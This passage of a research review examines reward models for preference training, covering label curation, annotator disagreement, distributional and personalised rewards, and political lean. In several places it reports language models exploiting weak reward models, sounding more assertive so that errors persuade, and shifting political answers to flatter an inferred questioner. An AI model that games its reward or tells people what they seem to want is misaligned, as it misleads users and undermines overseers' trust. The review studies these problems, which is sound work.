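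The model scored 77.3% on the human half of PPE and 83.4% on the correctness half, compared with 64.2% and 64.4% for the much larger INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. In the hard condition of RM-Bench, it chose the right response 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for INF-ORM. A pooled reward model evidently doesn't have to sacrifice correctness for style, at least when the labels are good enough.

The reward model averaged 80.0% on JudgeBench, while o3-mini, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 86.2% in its strongest setting. The reward model was better on knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%) and slightly better in mathematics, but much worse on reasoning (75.5% against 89.8%) and coding (78.6% against 100%). A reward model that gives its score immediately may miss bugs that could be found by working through the program.

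The researchers put far more work into the labels than into the loss function. A language model first described each pair by its kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. It also wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked these descriptions and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts, and for code they had to have a language model run the program.

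Next, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. Several language models labelled these, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

The second stage covered the rest of the data without human involvement. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if it matched their best reward model's prediction, and used language models to judge the other pairs again. They also checked the data with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. They kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

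Liu and colleagues pooled the comparisons only for training. When labelling, they used separate rules for objective and controversial pairs. The results are strong evidence against the claim that factual and stylistic comparisons need separate reward models or losses, but not evidence that developers can collect all comparisons in the same way.

### How much came from checking answers

An experiment in the first of the eight rounds tested some of the steps separately. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. The same annotators then labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

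| What annotators had | Average score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the description and guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from ordinary human labels could be chance, since reward models trained on the three sets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. Tools added 2.1 points to the gain from the descriptions and guidelines, or about two thirds of the total gain, which suggests that checking answers was the most valuable part of the human work.

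But the 2.1 points can't all be credited to checking against known answers. Annotators could also use general-purpose language models, which might also have improved their judgments of tone or completeness. The average includes both human-preference benchmarks and tests of correctness, and Liu and colleagues don't report this experiment's results by domain. The experiment also covers only one round, whereas the largest improvements came in the second stage, which used millions of automatically filtered pairs.

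In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of many pairs they had discarded, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the best model's score from 83.4% to 87.2% on the correctness half of PPE, and from 84.6% to 87.9% on factuality in RewardBench 2. Many of the original labels were probably wrong. If they had recorded differences in taste, reversing them would have replaced one person's opinion with another's, and it's hard to see why that would help with facts.

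The researchers compare their results with those of another group, which found that more data improves reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. One would expect this if accurate labels agree with each other while people's tastes differ.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

All these benchmarks use existing responses, but training could push a language model to write new ones whose authoritative tone hides errors. This is plausible because Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may also sound more assertive because they are good.

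To see whether training has this effect, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Cohere's Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores but without reinforcement learning on answers it generated itself. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. This is weak evidence, because the models also differed in size, training data and developer. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and recommend repeating it with equivalent starting models. They measured assertiveness, not whether people believed more of Llama 2's errors after the training.

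Kabir and colleagues found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. This suggests that a thorough, chatty style can lead readers to prefer answers that contain mistakes. The study doesn't show how much of that style came from training on human approval, since ChatGPT had also learned from ordinary text and written examples.

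A direct test would be to train copies of one language model on human approval, have people judge answers from before and after training, and check their judgments against an answer key. If people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training, the model would have become more convincing when wrong. The overall approval rate wouldn't be enough to show this, because it should also rise if the model becomes more accurate.

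Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses is a milder test of what happens under optimisation. Having more responses should help if the reward model recognises correct answers, but it also gives a model that can be fooled more chances to pick a wrong answer it scores highly. With Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as the number of responses grew, except for one small model on graduate-level science. Wang, He and colleagues report that some older reward models stopped improving or got worse with more responses.

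LMArena used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, then collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Four of the nine copies scored no higher than the original model. A reward model's accuracy on human comparisons predicted these votes better than its accuracy on correct answers did, which is unsurprising because the votes also measure human preference. Its scores in its weakest categories of prompt also predicted the votes better than its average score did. LMArena suggests that a language model can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. With only nine reward models, the pattern could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to judge a pooled reward model by its average alone.

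## Matters of taste and disagreement that is not error

Researchers can check a reward model's scores against an answer key when the question is about a dose or a proof, but on matters of taste they can only compare the scores with people's choices, which often differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often people disagree and why. They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for pairs that HelpSteer2's creators had discarded because annotators disagreed too much.

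They say that a pair has *diverging preferences* if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. (HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately, so the researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.)

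These percentages alone don't show that tastes differ. If four annotators all wanted the same thing but each picked the worse response by accident 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 40% of pairs. The strength of the preferences is better evidence. On 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs in the researchers' test sets, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. People who slip because two responses are about equally good would seldom report a significant preference, though people with a misconception might.

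To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the divided pairs by hand and sorted them into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two kinds of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
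| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
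| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a hostile question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two answers that name different algorithms for one problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, contrary to the usual assumption that dissenting labels are noise.

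The samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more from each to test them. Three of the researchers labelled the test pairs, and their agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method probably also undercounts errors, because anyone can see that one response is nearly seven times as long as the other, but not that an annotator misread the question. If an annotator rejected a long answer because of a mistake in it, the pair could easily look like a disagreement about length. Still, errors would have to be two to four times as common as the researchers found to play a part in even half of the disagreements.

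### Confident scores for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, one on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher, on pairs it hadn't seen.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
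|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the response that the majority rejected | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were as confident about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on, and slightly more confident when annotators had strong and opposite preferences. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only three or four percentage points lower when annotators disagreed. A reward model that predicted HelpSteer2's ratings directly behaved similarly.

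Training on every label corrected the reward model's overconfidence on average. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 76.2%, but agreed with annotators' individual labels only 66.3% of the time. For the model trained on all labels, the two figures were 64.7% and 64.8%. However, its probabilities did not distinguish the pairs that deserved more confidence from those that deserved less.

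With enough votes on a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss would make the reward gap match the split in votes, so the loss doesn't make this failure inevitable. But the network has to predict the split for a new pair from the text alone, and it evidently hadn't learned to do so from these datasets. Optimisation then magnifies the mistaken gaps, so a language model could give one response almost every time even if half the users would have preferred the other.

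### Low accuracy on matters of taste

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models predict taste when correctness plays little part. It uses 10,794 votes from LMArena's website on creative and everyday requests that didn't need technical accuracy. Two annotators checked 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92%.

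Seven reward models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness and safety, but their accuracy in predicting these votes ranged only from 60.0% to 68.7%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems to marketing emails. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

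Four standard reward models chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, little better than guessing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8%.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while 81.8% is the best model's score in English. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the three reasoning reward models averaged about 64.6% over both languages. One of them, also with 7 billion parameters, scored only 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model used as a judge, did worse than chance in both languages. So reasoning before judging doesn't by itself explain the best result.

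The 52.7% is uncertain too. In the results table, two quite different reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy varied by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry alone. But these figures match two elevenths and nine elevenths, so there may have been only 11 poems. The researchers also didn't match length closely. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

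A reward model's low accuracy on matters of taste could mean that people share no standard for it to learn. It could also mean that the model has learned another group's taste, or that it is too weak to predict what people prefer.

The 81.8% result shows that a missing standard can't be the whole explanation on WritingPreferenceBench, since a fairly small model could predict most of the English labels. But the researchers had partly created that standard by training annotators for eight hours, having them discuss disagreements and use a common scoring guide, and then dropping pairs without a majority. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the kind of pair on which Zhang and colleagues found people divided.

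The scoring guide also suggests that the reward models may have learned a different taste from the annotators'. It gives a low score to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph. Many people who compare chatbot answers like headings and lists, so a reward model trained on their choices could prefer the texts that these annotators marked down.

It is more plausible that LMArena's voters lack a shared standard. Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest general reasons for preferring each response, then checked whether the reasons for the winners differed from those for the losers. They found no separation, because some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. Training a 4-billion-parameter model directly on the votes hardly helped either. Its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on one test set and fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the other.

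But weak models are part of the explanation there too. An older Skywork reward model averaged 62.1% on these votes, while Skywork-Reward-V2, built on a Llama model of the same size, reached 68.7%.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the reward models are close to a ceiling of about 70%, in line with the 70–80% agreement usually found among annotators. Agreement among annotators doesn't establish that ceiling, because a reward model can match individual votes more often than two people match each other. Suppose people split 80:20 on every pair. Two of them would then agree 68% of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match 80% of the votes. If everyone instead agreed on 36% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people would still agree 68% of the time, but no model could match more than 68% of the votes. To find the ceiling, researchers would need several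 votes on each pair, and LMArena's visitors usually provide only one.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

If people are divided, a reward model could at least predict that they are. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single score for each response with a normal distribution that has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the rewards of A and B is then also normally distributed:

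$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for the fact that the same person tends to rate similar responses alike. In training, the researchers estimate ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

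Suppose A and B have equal means and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both are 1, it predicts that only 28% will call it a tie, while 14% will significantly prefer A and 14% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

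The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models, which had to treat a small gap between two responses' rewards as the sign of division, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The normal-distribution method scored 0.615 on MultiPref, about 0.16 more than the majority-label model, and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicts the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 0.648. The normal-distribution method also predicted annotators' choices at least as accurately as ordinary reward models.

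With an AUROC of 0.615, the method still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. How the distribution is trained also matters. The earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, scored 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy at predicting choices fell to 53.3%.

To train such a model, developers need several labels per pair, preferably with ties and strengths, or individual ratings, but only for part of the data. They can then use a reward model trained on a dataset like MultiPref to look for likely disagreement in data with one label per pair, which costs much less than hiring four annotators for all of it.

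### Margins that depend on agreement

A simpler remedy keeps the single score and adds a margin *m* to the loss. Like the margins of Khorasani and colleagues, those that Meta used for Llama 2, which Lambert credits with the idea, depend on how strongly annotators prefer a response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, set the margin by agreement between people instead. If *k* of *n* votes favour one response, then

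$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.4 for a seven-to-three vote and 0 for an even split. If the model already scores the chosen response 2 higher than the other, training pushes to widen that gap with a strength of 0.27 for a unanimous pair and 0.12 for an evenly split one. The loss therefore widens the gaps between responses when people agree, but doesn't shrink the others. An evenly split pair keeps the ordinary loss, and if the dataset has only one label for that pair, training still pushes the chosen response's score above the other's.

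Asking ten people about every pair would have been expensive, so the researchers sampled ten votes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained a small reward model and tested it on 150 pairs. For each pair, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, but barely changed on the 44 with a single correct answer (0.802 to 0.799).

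This is a small improvement on a small test. Ten samples from one language model measure that model's uncertainty, which may be high on a fact that people agree on or low on a matter that divides them. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can stand in for a varied population.

The form of the loss also matters. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2-Preference, compared a margin loss with a *scaled* loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. Suppose annotators prefer a response with strength 3 and the reward model scores it 1 higher than the alternative. The margin loss is 2.13, even though the order is right, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the preferred response 3 lower, the margin loss is 6.0 and the scaled loss is 9.1. The scaled loss thus concentrates more on pairs in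 the wrong order. If developers scaled the loss by annotator agreement in the same way, an evenly split pair would have no weight, whereas it would still contribute to a margin loss.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the thresholds between grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" together with the rewards, instead of using margins chosen by hand. But if a model fits every label, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss further, so the method needs a penalty to stop the thresholds growing without limit.

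### Telling the reward model what the user wants

Both remedies leave a single average taste in place. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a better estimate of the split doesn't help the 40%. The reward model could instead take a description *c* of what the user wants as another input, making the score *r*(*x*, *c*, *y*). If *c* is "the user prefers brief answers", nearly everyone would choose the short one, because *c* now accounts for the difference in taste.

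Jia and colleagues trained reward models to do this. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that favoured A and another that favoured B. Given either set, a 4-billion-parameter model picked the matching response about 97% of the time, whether or not the original voter had chosen it. Without criteria, the same model reached about 63%.

The 97% accuracy is probably higher than users would get in practice. GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria, so it could name the differences between them, whereas users would state their preferences before seeing any response. Accuracy remained above 90% when the researchers removed some criteria or replaced them with ones that favoured the other response, but these changes left most of the original criteria in place.

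The model that reached 97% accuracy read both responses together. When the researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss to score each response separately, accuracy fell to between 75% and 79%. Jia and colleagues point out that a criterion such as "more detailed" makes sense only as a comparison. Reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each answer, so a developer would have to find a way to turn those comparisons into scores.

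A user's stated preferences can reverse a ranking of models. When Jia and colleagues ranked 12 language models with Skywork-Reward-V2, which uses no information about the user, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. The same models came first and last with a stated preference for detailed analysis, but they swapped places with a stated preference for concise answers.

Users don't always say what they want, so developers may try to infer it from their history. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind nearly 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5, but rated both at least 4.5 for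 factual accuracy.

Without any information about the user, the best model chose the right answer between 72% and 76% of the time, depending on the subject. That is surprisingly high for a test of personal taste and suggests that many of the points would have appealed to most people. Raters also found the second kind of answer somewhat less helpful in general.

Giving ordinary reward models ten of the user's past questions and notes made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used the history to list what the user probably wanted. Reward models designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68% without the history. The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage, because some of them learn from several choices by the same person and here each user had asked only one question.

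Both approaches need information that ordinary comparisons don't contain. To use stated criteria, someone has to record why a person preferred a response, while inferred criteria require a dataset that links each choice to a user and that user's history. The language model must have the same information when it answers, or its answers will reflect an average taste.

Personalisation also treats every consistent preference as legitimate. A personalised reward model trained on the earlier paracetamol example would learn that 45% of users prefer to be told that the limit is 6 grams, and would reward the language model for telling them so.

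### What to do with a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers remove pairs that annotators disagree on from training or handle them specially, but they didn't train a language model to test either option. Removal is simpler and stops those pairs from pushing the model towards one taste. But it also discards pairs in which only a minority of annotators noticed a mistake, which are among the most useful for teaching correctness.

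Another option is to keep the pair but shrink its reward gap. In the earlier 70:30 example with β = 0.1, dividing the gap by ten on that prompt would make the language model give the two answers in the same 70:30 ratio as the annotators' preferences. This is appropriate for requests for poems or recipes, but not for questions about doses.

How a disagreement is handled should depend on its cause, and predicting that annotators will disagree doesn't show why they do. If they differ over length, the model can follow the user's instructions or past choices. If they understood the request differently, the model can ask what the user meant or answer both versions. If one response may contain an error, the developer should have someone check it and then keep the full reward gap in favour of the correct answer.

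Current evaluations can penalise a model for doing some of this. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model judge that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On a set of unclear requests, its average score was 8.48 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for those that asked for clarification.

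The researchers also used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests that relies on such a judge. By their reading, 21 of the prompts were ones where some models complied and others refused, and eight were unclear. In six of those eight, one model asked the user for clarification, and it lost in five of the six. This is a very small sample, but a developer who selects models by their WildBench scores would have some reason to train them to guess instead of asking.

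## Moral and political comparisons in a pooled reward model

A pooled reward model trained on few political comparisons may score political answers partly by what it learned from factual comparisons. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first direct test of this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, then used them to score political opinions.

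### Training on facts and testing on politics

The researchers used four sets of truths and falsehoods. FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth set, 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. The researchers found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

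They then trained reward models on each dataset, without using human preference data. The starting models were three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), an open family of language models. They repeated each combination of dataset and model size five times with different splits of the data.

For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and this lean usually grew with model size. The 12 results aren't independent, because all the reward models scored the same statements and came from one family of language models.

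Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher. They used a regression to estimate how the lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the general effect for right-leaning statements (−0.516 for the ordinary reward models and −0.050 for those trained on facts) and the effect for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

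| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The numbers are mostly much larger for the ordinary reward models. But reward models can score on different scales, so a general effect ten times as large doesn't mean the lean is ten times as strong.

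Small gaps can still matter. If we read the 0.23 for labour unions as a Bradley-Terry gap, the left-leaning statement has a 56% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, optimisation would raise the odds in its favour to about 10 to 1.

### Why facts might shift political scores

The reward models trained on facts leaned left much more on labour unions than on climate change. This doesn't fit well with one possible explanation for the lean, that facts bear on policy. Someone who learns that human activity is warming the climate has a reason to support limits on emissions, and a reward model that has learned to favour true statements might similarly score such policies higher. But it's hard to see which facts in a science quiz would favour unions.

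The lean could also come from associations that the language model picked up in pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. Encyclopaedias and textbooks may resemble left-leaning writing in tone and vocabulary. If so, training a reward model to prefer encyclopaedic text would also raise its scores for left-leaning writing, regardless of which policies are better.

Finally, the datasets themselves could cause the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", a reward model could mark down both because of those words. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed the same lean as the larger models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording probably explains the result there, but its results didn't match theirs on the other three datasets. Simple differences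 in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lean, though a classifier limited to three-word sequences could miss something like a measured tone.

The political statements may not be evenly matched. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as any other citizen. The right-leaning statement is that marriage should be only between a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Many conservatives would agree with the first and find the second harsher than their own view. When the researchers used a small language model to classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some reward models may simply have given the milder statement a higher score.

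A useful control would be to train reward models on reversed labels, so that they prefer falsehoods. If those models leaned right, the lean would depend on something that distinguishes true statements from false ones. If they still leaned left, the language model or the political statements would be the more likely source. This control wouldn't separate the effects of policy-relevant facts from those of associations with factual writing, since reversing the labels would reverse both.

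### Evidence from later reward models

Nobody seems to have repeated the truthfulness experiment with newer reward models, but later work supports the idea that pretraining matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way before preference training.

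Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on the same comparisons with the same settings. Training narrowed the difference, but the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two at that point. If a dataset contains only a few hundred moral comparisons, the choice of language model could therefore affect the moral scores more than the annotators do.

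Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Neither set of values is exclusive to the left or the right, so these experiments don't measure political lean. Christian and colleagues present pretraining as the source of reward models' biases, but for the political lean this is still an inference.

Researchers also disagree about whether pretrained language models lean left. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which these models started further right and moved left with later training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that pretrained models already made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the lean was generally milder than in chat models. In both cases, training after pretraining appears to move models left.

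Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a result that is hard to reconcile with a general left lean. Elle gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They matched people with more extreme political views, on either side, relatively poorly. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, were also among the three that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left.

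The two methods may explain the difference. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two opposed statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole distribution of answers resembled a group's. A reward model that scores every option about the same would resemble any group whose members are divided, whatever the group's politics. Elle also added a description of a demographic group to the prompt, but this didn't reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

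"Left-leaning" may also oversimplify what the reward models trained on facts had learned. They leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Americans in which positions on these two issues were among those that followed the usual liberal-conservative division least closely.

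Reward models do better on moral questions about which most people agree. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that five leading reward models preferred an action that followed a social norm to one that broke it in 88% to 95% of cases. The prompt made a large difference. A 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the morally acceptable action only 39.4% of the time with one prompt, but 99.6% of the time with a prompt that explicitly asked for it. A different prompt might change the political results as well. A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee less bias, since scores had almost no correlation (−0.09) with the size of gender bias across 24 reward models.

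*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six finished language models also leaned left on three different tests. But their answers moved right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, so a test may partly measure how a model adapts to the apparent questioner. These results also can't show how much of the lean comes from a reward model, since finished models have been through several other stages of training.

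### Labels that express no attitude

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators' labels express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When the same people are asked again months later, their answers can be close to random.

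Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of label. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person rated the same response more than once.

| Kind of label | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no view | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
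| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the task failed to capture a view | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, though not always a settled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

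Developers can test whether an annotator's judgments are consistent by showing the same item again later, rewording it without changing the meaning, or swapping the order of the responses. They can also check whether the annotator's answers to different questions about the same value fit together. These tests would not reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, because both could be consistent. To discover that, developers would need to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

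In PRISM, the same person's ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were, the figure was 35.7%. One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, in which the prompt and response were identical both times, and labelled 57% of them non-attitudes. That percentage covers only inconsistent cases, since they had already set aside the consistent ones. The classification is partly circular. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives people anything to have a view about, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting almost has to count as a non-attitude. On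 moral and political content, they mostly found constructed preferences, so the more common problem with contested questions may be opinions that depend on which consideration comes to mind first.

Averaging more labels doesn't remove either problem. Suppose 40% of annotators have no view and pick at random, while 80% of the rest prefer answer A. A then gets 68% of the votes, and adding annotators only makes that figure more precise. Random choices still leave A with a majority. But if the 40% choose the longer answer, B, 70% of the time, and the rest favour A by 55 to 45, A gets only 45% of the votes. The reward model then learns to prefer B, although most annotators with a view prefer A.

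Some evidence suggests that inconsistent labels are lopsided in this way. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Lopsided labels could affect how often a model refuses, and refusals were already a source of disagreement among MultiPref's annotators.

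The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to vary, so they will look consistent even if they pay little attention. Removing the inconsistent annotators could replace a divided verdict on safety with the verdict of the strictest people in the sample. In PluriHarms, neither annotators' demographics nor their ideology explained much of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't solve the problem by hiring from different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering labels in this way improves a reward model.

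### What a score could represent

Even if every annotator has a settled view, developers must decide what a high score on a contested question should mean. If it means that most annotators agree with the answer, optimisation can turn a 60:40 split among annotators into a model that almost always argues the majority's side. But annotators seldom have the authority to settle the question for other people.

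The score could instead preserve the spread of opinion, so that the model produces arguments for each view about as often as people hold it. But a user normally reads only one answer. If 60% of users read a case against the death penalty and 40% read a case for it, the answers as a whole reflect public opinion, even though each user sees only one side.

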